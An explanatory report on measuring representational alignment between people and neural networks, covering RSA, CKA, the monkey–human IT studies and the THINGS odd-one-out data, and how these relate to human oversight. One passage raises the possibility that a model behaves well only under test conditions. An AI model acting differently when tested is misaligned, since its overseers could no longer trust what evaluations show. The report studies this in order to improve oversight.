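# Measuring representational alignment between humans and neural networks

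## What it means for a person and a network to share a representation

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems organise the same things in the same way. The systems can be two people, a person and a monkey, or two computer programs. This report focuses on a person and an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units whose connections change during training. Psychologists measure representational alignment to learn whether people of different cultures or ages see the world alike. Neuroscientists use it to decide which network best models a region of the brain, and machine-learning researchers hope that a network organised in a human way will cope better with unfamiliar material. Another hope is that people might find such a network easier to predict, understand and correct. Representational alignment is easily confused with a more modest achievement,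 in which a network gets better at copying what people say and choose.

### Comparing relations instead of parts

A representation is the internal state that a system forms in response to a stimulus. When a person looks at a mug, that state is a pattern of activity across neurons. When a network receives a photograph of the mug, the state is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one unit's response.

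Suppose a network has only two units, and produces (0, 0) for a mug, (5, 0) for a bowl and (0, 12) for a hammer. (These numbers are invented, and real networks have far more units.) Each pair of numbers represents its object as a point on a plane, and is called the object's embedding. By Pythagoras, the distance is 5 from mug to bowl, 12 from mug to hammer and 13 from bowl to hammer. The set of all pairwise distances is the network's representational geometry. Here the mug and the bowl are close together and the hammer is far from both, which is roughly how most people would group them.

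A second network with three units might produce (7, 7, 7) for the mug, (7, 7, 12) for the bowl and (7, 19, 7) for the hammer. Comparing these lists number by number with the first network's would be meaningless because their lengths differ. But the distances between the three lists are again 5, 12 and 13, so the two networks have the same geometry.

Nobody can match a person's neurons one to one with a network's units, and the two differ in number, material and how they respond over time. Researchers can instead compare how each system relates objects to one another, such as a mug to a bowl and a bowl to a hammer. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set out this idea in 1970 under the name second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a match of structure. A first-order isomorphism would hold between an object and its own representation, so that something square in the head represented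 a square. A second-order isomorphism holds between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. On Shepard and Chipman's account, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of "a green flash or the taste of a persimmon".

When a comparison uses only a few stimuli, the relations among them can match in two systems that represent different properties. A system that represented only weight, for example, might also place the mug near the bowl and far from the hammer. Detecting this would require more stimuli, chosen more carefully.

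### Five components and three aims

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning developed such comparisons separately, under names such as "latent space alignment" and "conceptual alignment", and often repeated work already done in another field. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) proposed a common description in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. They found that most studies have five components that the researcher controls: the data, the systems, the measurements, the embeddings and the alignment function. Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott's 2017 study of musical rhythm illustrates each component. It is a good first example because both of its systems are groups of people, and no one doubts that people have representations to compare.

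The data are the stimuli that both systems receive. Jacoby and McDermott used every three-interval rhythm with a fixed total duration, *i*₁ + *i*₂ + *i*₃ = *T*, except those with an interval too short to tap.

The systems were 23 participants in the United States and 15 Tsimané, a people of the Bolivian Amazon. Each turns a stimulus into an internal state, and no experimenter can observe that state directly in a person.

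In this experiment, the measurements are taps. A participant heard a random rhythm and tapped it back, and the average of the taps became the next rhythm to copy. After a fixed number of rounds, typically five, a new random rhythm began. Small copying errors accumulate and pull the rhythm toward whatever the listener expects to hear. Under conditions that an experimenter can check, the final rhythms are a sample of those expectations.

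The researchers then embedded each group's measurements in a form that could be compared. From the group's last two rounds, they computed a density, a smooth map over all possible three-interval rhythms that is high where many reproductions ended up. The American map is *V* and the Tsimané map is *W*.

The alignment function reduces the two embeddings to one number. In the framework's account of the study, that function is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each map with their average, *M* = ½(*V* + *W*):

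JSD(*V*, *W*) = ½ Σ *V* (log *V* − log *M*) + ½ Σ *W* (log *W* − log *M*)

The sums run over all the rhythms. The result is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they part.

The peaks were at rhythms whose intervals form simple whole-number ratios. A later replication with 39 groups in 15 countries found peaks near such ratios everywhere, though their relative weight varied considerably from place to place. This matters for scores in general, because a single divergence may be the same whether two groups share all their categories but favour them to different degrees or have different categories altogether.

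To compare a person with a network, a researcher presents both with the same data, such as photographs, measures their responses, and applies an alignment function to the measurements. For the network, the measurements are the activations of one layer, which anyone with access to the network can record completely. For the person, they might be brain scans, or choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The alignment function is often a correlation between the two systems' tables of distances, a method known as representational similarity analysis (RSA). Because the person's representation must always be inferred from behavior or brain scans, some of the apparent difference between person and network may come from the measurement method.

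Sucholutsky and colleagues sort the studies by three aims. Measuring means finding how far two systems agree without changing either, as in the rhythm study. Bridging means mapping the representations of at least one system into a space that both can share. Neuroscientists do this when they map the brain scans of several people, whose brains differ in shape, into the activation space of one network and then average them. Increasing means changing a system so that it agrees better with another, for instance by training a small network to reproduce the representations of a large one. A person who hopes to make networks easier to oversee aims to increase alignment, but will rely on the tools for measuring it to know whether anything has improved.

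Measures of representational alignment can give different results for the same two systems. In an example from Sucholutsky and colleagues, one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. Fitting a regression from one system to the other would rate them as identical, because each contains everything needed to reconstruct the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would rate them as very dissimilar, because signal A dominates the distances in one and signal B in the other. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things. The organisers of a hackathon at CCN 2025, a computational neuroscience conference, noted that there is still little consensus on which measure best identifies similarity between systems.

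Most measures of alignment give more weight to large differences between representations than to small ones. But a network may rely heavily on a signal that barely changes its activations. The alignment score can then be high despite a serious mismatch in something a supervisor would want to know about.

The choice of data can also make a person and a network seem more alike than they are. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, so things shaped like cats have fur. A person who recognises objects by shape and a network that recognises them by texture can therefore look alike until they are tested on a picture in which the two cues conflict. Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend mixing natural stimuli with controlled ones that separate such cues, and testing on categories held back from the analysis.

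Some researchers have a more fundamental objection to comparing representations. They hold that intelligence lies in the ongoing interaction between a creature and its surroundings, and that it is a mistake to reduce a brain's changing responses to a fixed table of "representations". The framework's pragmatic answer is to count an internal response as a representation insofar as it plays that role in the system's behaviour. This seems a fair working answer, but it makes the value of any alignment score depend on what the measured states do, which the score does not measure.

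### Equal outputs from unequal representations

Behavioural alignment is agreement between two systems' outputs or choices, regardless of the representations that produce them. For example, bubblesort and quicksort both sort a list of numbers, but in different ways. Bubblesort repeatedly goes through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers to one side and the larger to the other, and repeats the process on each side. Both return the same sorted list, so someone who saw only the results could not tell which program had run.

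A system forms a representation, then uses a mapping to turn that internal state into an output, such as a choice or a word. If two systems behave differently, their representations, their mappings or both must differ. If the mappings are known to be the same, a difference in behaviour therefore refutes the claim that the systems share a representation. Identical behaviour reveals very little about either the representations or the mappings, so it cannot establish that claim.

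It is also unsafe to infer similar behaviour from similar representations. Two systems can have similar representations early in their processing but diverge later and give different outputs. Sucholutsky and colleagues state that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. Researchers who wanted only human-like outputs could therefore aim for those directly.

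They still think representations are worth studying because representations and outputs are closely coupled in practice. A network's initial representations limit what it will learn to output, and learning to produce those outputs changes its representations. They cite an experiment in which Meenakshi Khosla and Leila Wehbe trained networks to predict activity in people's high-level visual areas. The trained networks then classified images and judged similarity in a human-like way. Their second reason concerns trust. People can check a model's outputs only in situations they have thought to test, and good outputs there don't show whether the model will continue to behave well or only appears to under test conditions. Examining its representations might help distinguish these cases.

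Representational and behavioural alignment are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Much of the evidence about human representations consists of judgments that people make when an experimenter asks, and these judgments are themselves behaviour. A network fitted to such judgments may have acquired some of the organisation behind them, or it may have learned only to reproduce them. Researchers cannot tell which from its score on the judgments it was fitted to.

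### Why shared representations matter for control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared harm for which no person could properly answer. It requires that a system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one designer or user who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) develops these two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. One is that the humans and AI agents in a system have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system and its context. These representations cover the task, the division of roles, the desired outcome and each side's abilities and limits, and both sides must be able to update them as circumstances change.

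A stark example of a mismatch is a car whose driver believes the automation has control while the automation is set up as though the driver had it. A mismatch can also arise with hiring software that scores recorded interviews from facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. An employer who wants to know who is creative or works well in a team will misread the scores unless the software's criteria for those qualities roughly match what the employer and the applicants mean by them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise makes it a first requirement that people understand how a system reaches its decisions. It also ties control to accountability, because when something goes wrong, people who can show that they met reasonable obligations of control give others a clear basis for judging their responsibility.

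The compatible-representations property is not an endorsement of alignment scores. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived it from theory and did not test experimentally whether more compatible representations give people more control. They also use "representation" broadly, to mean something close to what psychologists call a mental model. A vision network could match people perfectly on mugs and hammers but represent nothing about who is steering. Compatible representations also need not be identical. A driver needs to know what the car cannot detect, for example, and the two should hardly be expected to share that knowledge.

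"Oversight" here means a person's ability to predict a model, understand it, correct it and catch its errors. An employer can predict the hiring software if she can say beforehand which applicants will pass. She understands it if she can say what the scores depend on, and she can correct it if her intervention changes its results in the way she intended. She catches its errors if she notices a bad score without someone pointing it out. She can have some of these abilities without the others. Long experience might teach her whom the software rejects but not why, and formal authority to overrule it is of little use if she approves whatever it recommends.

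Imitation is behavioural alignment with people as the target: a model reproduces human judgments or choices, whatever its internal workings. If software passed exactly the applicants this employer would have passed, it would imitate her perfectly, and she could predict its decisions by consulting her own opinion. But she would understand its workings no better than before, and she would struggle to catch its mistakes because she would make the same ones. Imitation can therefore improve one of the four abilities while doing nothing for another, or even harming it, so a gain in human-likeness has to be checked against each ability separately.

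Sucholutsky and colleagues add two risks. Greater representational alignment could make it harder to detect that a text, video or conversation comes from an AI system, and people will not oversee a system they do not know is there. The second risk comes from the choice of people to align with. The Tsimané and the Americans weighted the same rhythms differently, and a network trained to match one group's judgments would carry that group's habits to everyone else who used it, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

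## Comparing monkey and human brains: representational similarity analysis

In 2008, differences in recording methods made it hard to compare monkey and human brains. Neuroscientists recorded monkeys' brains with electrodes, one cell at a time, and people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, or voxels, that each contain many cells. No cell in the monkey recordings had a counterpart in the human ones. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur et al., 2008) avoided this problem by using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

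### Ninety-two pictures and two species

Both species saw the same 92 photographs of isolated objects, including human and animal faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for about a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded the activity of 674 cells in their inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region late in the visual pathway that serves object recognition. Four people saw the pictures in a scanner, one every four seconds, and their only task was to watch a small cross for changes of colour. For each person, the researchers kept the 316 IT voxels that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate runs.

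Each picture was represented by 674 firing rates for the monkeys and 316 voxel responses for a person. For each species, the researchers calculated how much the responses differed between the two pictures in each of the 4,186 pairs. The resulting two tables had a correlation of 0.49. The researchers also shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high.

Much of the agreement came from categories. A clustering algorithm given no category labels split the pictures into animate and inanimate objects in both species, and found clusters of faces and of bodies among the animate ones. The two species also agreed within the broad groups, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate objects and 0.20 among inanimate ones. Among human faces the correlation was −0.05, effectively zero. That test was weak because it used only 12 pictures, but human IT also separated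 human faces more sharply than monkey IT did. The overall correlation of 0.49 obscures this variation, from good agreement about animate objects in general to perhaps none about individual human faces.

In people, early visual cortex, where processing of an image begins, showed no such clusters. Simple computer models based on colour, silhouette or blurred pixels did not show them either, so resemblance between the images cannot easily explain the grouping in IT. The dissimilarities in a person's early visual cortex still correlated at 0.38 with those in IT, because objects of similar shape tended to evoke similar responses in both. Since two regions with visibly different organisations can correlate this much, a single moderate score is weak evidence that two representations are organised alike.

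In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that people tend to judge two objects similar when the objects evoke similar activity in human IT. Activity in IT predicted these judgments better than activity in early visual cortex or any of the computational models they tested.

### The calculation, step by step

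Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, turned the method into software and set out its steps. The starting point is a response pattern for each stimulus, a list with one number per cell, voxel or network unit. For every pair of stimuli, the analyst then computes a dissimilarity. A common choice, and the one in the 2008 study, is one minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns:

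d(x, y) = 1 − r(x, y)

r(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are unit *i*'s responses to the two stimuli, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all units. The dissimilarity is 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. It is also 0 when one stimulus excites every unit twice as strongly as the other, so the measure can discard real information. *Explaining the Human Visual Brain Challenge 2019* (2019) gives an example in which every unit responds with +1 to one image and −1 to another. Subtracting the averages leaves only zeros, so the difference disappears. Adding irrelevant units that always respond with 0 makes the dissimilarity 2.

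The dissimilarities go into a square matrix with one row and one column per stimulus. Its diagonal is all zeros and its lower half mirrors its upper half, so the comparison uses only the upper triangle, which has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries for *N* stimuli. The dissimilarities can come from a brain, a network's activations, people's similarity judgments, or a language model's ratings.

With four objects the triangle has six entries. The following dissimilarities are invented, and rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

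| Pair | Human | Rank | Model | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.9 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 0.8 | 3 | 0.9 | 6 | 9 |
| cat–car | 0.85 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| cat–truck | 0.95 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| car–truck | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 14. With *n* = 6 pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

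ρ = 1 − 6 · 14 / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6

Most of the disagreement comes from one pair, dog and truck, which the model places furthest apart. A Pearson correlation of the same two columns gives 0.86, because it is raised by the wide gap in both systems between the distances for the two within-group pairs and the rest. The 0.49 for monkeys and people was a Pearson correlation. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because a scanner may distort distances in unknown ways while roughly preserving their order. They prefer a different rank statistic, Kendall's τ_A, when some candidate models predict many tied distances. In their simulation, two crude category models got higher Spearman correlations than the model that had generated the data. For the four objects, τ_A is 0.47.

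To test whether 0.6 is better than chance, the analyst shuffles the object labels of one matrix, recomputes the correlation and counts how often a shuffle does as well as the true labelling. The usual significance tables do not apply because each object appears in three of the six pairs, so the entries are not independent. Four objects allow 24 labellings, and eight of them give 0.6 or more. These are the eight that keep the two animals together and the two vehicles together. A random labelling would do as well one time in three, so the example is no evidence of anything beyond the division between animals and vehicles. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven stimuli, and their software requires 20. With a dozen or more participants, they prefer to test whether the correlation is consistent across people, so that the result applies to people outside the experiment. A later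 toolbox, described in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, can treat both the people and the stimuli as samples from larger populations.

Many poor models score above chance, so it also helps to know the highest score a model could reach. People differ and scans are noisy, so no model can match every participant's matrix perfectly. The best achievable score is called the noise ceiling, and Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. Correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's gives the upper bound, which is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving the person out of the average gives the lower bound. If the bounds in the four-object example were 0.55 and 0.65, the model's 0.6 would be as good as the data could show. If they were 0.85 and 0.9, the model would leave part of the human geometry unexplained.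 Reaching a low ceiling does not show that a model matches people closely, because better measurements might still reveal a difference.

### From monkeys to networks

The same procedure can compare a brain with a computer model. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared each of 37 model representations with the IT data from the earlier study. The models ranged from hand-designed image features to a deep neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled examples to classify photographs.

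The deep network matched human IT most closely. The match improved from layer to layer, and the last layers came close to the noise ceiling but did not reach it. Models with little or no training on labels often grouped human faces, which look similar, but they did not cluster human faces with animal faces or separate animate from inanimate things.

The researchers then reworked the deep network's features. On a separate set of 884 images, they trained three simple classifiers to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. The outputs of these classifiers alone reached the ceiling. Combining them with the network's layers, weighted to fit the human dissimilarities, did better still on images not used in the fit. The same treatment did not work for the weaker models, so the deep network must have contained information that they lacked. But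 it did not weight that information as humans do until the researchers chose which divisions to emphasise. A person overseeing such a network would be dealing with the original, which the reworked version's score would not describe.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two systems' activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. In its common linear form,

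CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ ) = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √( Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ² )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ are tables of similarity: each entry multiplies two stimuli's patterns unit by unit and adds up the results. The right-hand form shows the kinship with RSA. Both methods build one table per system and compare the tables. RSA usually compares the order of the dissimilarities, whereas CKA compares the similarities themselves, size included. As *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out, RSA also leaves the distance and the correlation to the analyst, while CKA fixes both.

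The choice matters because each version is insensitive to different changes. In the table below, "yes" means the score stays the same when one system's activations change in the way described. The last column is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the weighted combinations of units that correlate most strongly across the two systems.

| Change to one system | RSA with 1 − r | RSA with Euclidean distance | Linear CKA | CCA |
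|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all the patterns together | not in general | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiply every activation by the same positive number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiply the pattern for one stimulus only | yes | no | no | no |
| Stretch the responses of one unit | no | no | no | yes |

The mug, bowl and hammer of the two invented networks in the previous section would get a CKA of 1, since one set of points is a shifted and rotated copy of the other. CCA also tolerates stretching, which a network's next layer can always undo. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this tolerance gives two systems the same score, whatever they represent, when both have at least as many independent units as there are stimuli. CKA avoids this problem, and it could match corresponding layers in networks that had started training from different random values, where CCA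 failed. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that with brain data, which typically have few stimuli and many voxels, the standard CKA formula gives nearly the same score after someone shuffles the data, so researchers need a corrected version.

### High scores from different cues

Two systems can have similar distances between their representations of the same stimuli even if they respond to different cues. With ordinary photographs, for example, one system might respond to shape and the other to texture. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built extreme cases in which they knew which cues each system used.

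Researchers trained one network normally on small photographs in ten categories. They trained another on photographs with a single pixel added to each, at a position that revealed the category. This second network learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying perfectly when it was there and hardly better than chance when it was missing. The researchers had arranged the positions so that categories far apart in the normal network's geometry had pixels far apart in the image. On photographs with the pixel, the two networks' RSA score came close to that of two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the normal network's geometry. In a further experiment, networks that relied on a small patch matched recordings from monkey IT as well as a network that used the photographed objects did.

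For the 2008 pictures, the researchers placed the pixels by category only and did not need to fit their positions to the human IT data. Pixels for animate things were near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were near those for other faces. A network that used these pixels matched human IT as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Since real categories form hierarchies of this kind, many cues in natural images could be spaced in the same way.

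Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are probable as well as possible. Their experiments prove that such mistakes can happen, but it is less clear that they are likely. To show that a published match rests on such a cue, someone would have to find the cue, which they acknowledge is hard. The pixel-reading network's score was correct, because its geometry did resemble that of human IT. A philosopher who holds that representations get their content entirely from their relations to one another might say that the two represented the pictures alike. But a person relying on the network would expect it to fail when a dog is hard to see, and would be baffled when it failed on a clear photograph without the pixel.

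The best remedy is to change the stimuli. The scores fell when the pixel whose position indicated each image's category was removed. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024) recommends that RSA studies manipulate images in ways a theory suggests. Holding back some images for the final test, as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did, does not help if the misleading cue is present throughout the collection. Holding back whole categories is a stricter test, because a network that has learned a pixel position for each of ten categories has not learned one for an eleventh.

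Controversial stimuli are images constructed so that two models disagree about them. The experimenter shows these images to people and compares their answers with the models'. For example, if one network recognises dogs and another relies on a pixel whose position indicates the class, a photograph of a dog with the pixel in the aeroplane position would separate them. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte used this approach in 2020 to compare networks that recognised digits and small photographs, and none of their models fully predicted people's answers. The method needs at least two models, and it can't reveal a difference from humans that the models share, such as reliance on the same pixel.

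### Small signals that matter

A weak signal can have little effect on a similarity score even when one of the systems depends on it. Suppose a network encodes a moving object's size in one unit, as +5 or −5, and whether it is approaching in another, as +0.5 or −0.5. A second network encodes only size, in the same way. If *X* is the first network's response matrix for the four possible combinations, *X*ᵀ*X* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the CKA between the two networks is 10,000 / (100.005 × 100), or about 0.99995. If the two signals were equally strong, it would be about 0.71. The first network's next layer could still multiply the weak signal by a large weight, so that every decision depends on it.

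Trained networks have this problem too. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue in *Representation biases* (2025) that representations favour features that are easy to compute. Networks that had learned both an easy task and a hard one looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy task. The similarity was real, since both kinds of network used the easy feature and it affected their behaviour. But an analyst who didn't already know to look for the hard feature could miss it. This matters for oversight because the features an overseer hasn't thought of are the most likely to cause surprise.

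Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys. They also checked whether a decoder could recover from the artificial data what the monkeys had been doing or seeing. CKA came close to its maximum while some of this information was still missing. Optimizing for CKA reproduced the directions of greatest variance first, and those with less variance only near the end. Angular Procrustes rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Optimizing for it reproduced the lower-variance directions much earlier.

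One approach is to compare only task-relevant information. The method in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) decodes a decision from each system's activity and correlates the decisions across images. This takes a weak signal into account if the task depends on it, but researchers must first choose the task.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) shows that networks can solve the same nonlinear problem with different dissimilarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four model neurons that respond to directions around a circle. If the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each of those four directions excites a different neuron, so their response patterns don't overlap.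 If all the preferences shift by 45 degrees, each direction excites two neurons and neighbouring directions share one, which raises the similarity between neighbours from 0 to 0.5. Another layer can read off the direction perfectly in either case, so the similarities differ even though the two sets of neurons are equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike. This equivalence doesn't extend to other tasks.

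### Choosing a measure

The faults of individual measures matter more because the measures often disagree about which networks are most human-like. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined the scores of 80 vision models on 69 measures from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with primate brains and behaviour. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Among a smaller set of models, scores on people's odd-one-out choices agreed better with measures of early visual cortex than with other measures of behaviour. The top two models on the benchmark ranked only 71st and 75th on brain data, because good behavioural scores had raised their averages.

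Some of this disagreement is expected because the 69 measures use different data as well as different formulas. But Cloos and colleagues still found disagreement when they kept the data fixed. The choice of formula changed which network came out closest to recordings from two regions of monkey cortex. There was also no common standard for a good score, since an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 could be good for one set of recordings while another set required more than 0.8.

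*Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well different measures of representational similarity separate families of models. It found that stricter measures, which allow less freedom in fitting one system to another, separate them better, and it advises researchers to choose a measure by the distinction they want to draw, not by its popularity. The test assumes that models of one family should resemble each other most, which need not be true. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combines measures that range from strict to flexible, allowing only matches between individual units, rotations, or arbitrary linear maps. Using several measures helps because disagreements between them can be informative, as with the two systems in the previous section that carried signals A and B in opposite proportions.

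Agreement among measures provides some reassurance about a finding. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, repeated its analysis with Spearman's correlation in place of Pearson's and obtained almost identical brain maps, correlated at 0.99. CKA preserved the main division between two processing routes. The choice of formula therefore did not produce the finding, but all three analyses used the same scans and pictures. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* argues that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. For example, under the same formula, the pixel-reading network's geometry matched that of human IT on one set of pictures but not on another.

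## Millions of odd-one-out judgments: the THINGS triplet experiment

The comparison of monkeys and people used 92 pictures, a small sample of what people can recognise. A broader sample of 1,854 objects has 1,717,731 pairs, too many for one person to judge. Researchers therefore needed a question that thousands of people could answer quickly and in the same way. One solution is the odd-one-out triplet, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two.

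### Why three pictures instead of a rating

Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, prefer triplets to pairwise similarity ratings partly because people use rating scales differently. On a scale from 1 to 7, two people who find a pair of objects equally similar may rate it 5 and 3, and averaging their ratings mixes differences of opinion with differences in how people use the scale. A triplet has only three possible answers, so there is no scale to interpret. Picking the odd one out also amounts to picking the most similar pair, so each choice gives some information about three similarities.

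Earlier researchers had asked people to list the properties of objects. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) argues that such lists record whether an object has a property but not to what degree, and that people leave out properties that the situation doesn't bring to mind. For example, few people asked about tomatoes will mention that they can be thrown.

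Another method shows a reference object and asks which of several others is most like it. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that people then compare the others only on the reference's most prominent property. A triplet has no reference, and a single property will seldom settle all three comparisons. This is a conjecture, and the various methods may not even measure the same thing. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compared eight similarity tasks because little was known about whether they do.

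The third picture also gives context to the other two. A person might pair a tomato with milk when the third picture is a table, since both are food, but pair the milk with wine when the third picture is wine. Beside a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because an unhappy audience could throw either. These examples come from Zheng and colleagues, who treat the many objects shown with an object as a stand-in for the many situations in which a person might encounter it. Researchers get a single number for tomato and milk by averaging the probability that people pair them over all 1,852 possible third objects.

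### Who judged what

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, published 4.70 million of these judgments. Their 1,854 objects, from aardvark to zucchini, represent the things that American English can name and a photograph can show. Participants saw one photograph of each, without a caption. The number of possible triplets is

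1,854 · 1,853 · 1,852 / 6 ≈ 1.06 billion

so the judgments cover less than half of one percent of them. The researchers drew the triplets at random but kept the pairs balanced, and any two objects appeared together about eight times on average. Outside some small test sets, only one person judged each triplet.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned ten cents per set of 20 triplets and could do as many sets as they liked. The instructions told them to focus on the object but did not explain what should count as odd. The median response time was 2.8 seconds. The researchers excluded workers who were repeatedly too fast, whose answers were too repetitive, or who had reported more than three different ages. This removed about 15% of the judgments and left 12,340 of the 14,025 workers.

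Three random objects are seldom all birds or all tools, so the judgments mostly concern coarse-grained similarity. More data also helped modestly with fine-grained similarity, as Hebart and colleagues had hoped. They compared how well the full collection and an earlier release of 1.46 million judgments predicted eight older sets of ratings within categories such as animals, fruit and vehicles. The full collection did better on seven of the eight sets, with an average gain in correlation of 0.041.

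### From similarities to choices

To recover similarities from choices, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one gives every pair of objects a similarity *S* and assumes that people tend to keep the most similar pair together. For objects *a*, *b* and *c*,

p(*a* is odd) = exp(*S*_bc) / [exp(*S*_ab) + exp(*S*_ac) + exp(*S*_bc)]

This function, the softmax, turns three numbers into three probabilities that sum to 1. The numerator contains the similarity between *b* and *c* because *a* is more likely to be the odd one out when *b* and *c* are more similar. Suppose the similarity is 2.0 for dog and cat, 0.5 for dog and car, and 0.3 for cat and car.

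| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Similarity | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | dog–cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.71 |
| Cat | dog–car | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| Dog | cat–car | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.13 |

The exponentials sum to 10.39, and dividing each by that sum gives its probability. Adding the same amount to all three similarities would not change the probabilities. Doubling the similarities would raise the car's probability to 0.92, and halving them would lower it to 0.53. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) use this effect of scaling to make a model's simulated choices as variable as people's, dividing all its similarities by a constant called the temperature.

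The probabilities reflect two kinds of variation. One person may answer the same triplet differently on different occasions, and two people may disagree consistently. Zheng and colleagues pooled many people's answers and did not try to separate the two kinds.

### Finding the dimensions

Fitting a separate similarity for each of the 1.7 million pairs would leave about eight appearances to estimate each one. Zheng and colleagues instead used a method called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), which gives every object a short list of numbers and computes all the similarities from those lists. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, the first dimension might stand for being an animal and the second for being found on streets. With invented values of (1.25, 0.5) for the dog, (1.48,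 0.3) for the cat and (0, 1) for the car, the dot product of dog and cat is 1.85 + 0.15 = 2.0. Dog and car give 0.5, and cat and car give 0.3, as in the table.

The fitting starts with 90 random numbers per object. For each triplet, the program computes the three dot products and the choice probabilities, then adjusts the numbers to make this total smaller:

−Σ log p(the choice a person made) + λ Σ *x*

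The first sum falls as the model gives higher probability to people's actual choices. The second sum adds up every entry *x* in every list. This penalty drives many of the entries that do little to improve the predictions toward zero. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers choose the value that gives the best predictions of judgments held back from the fitting. No entry may be negative, so each one can be read as how much of some quality an object has.

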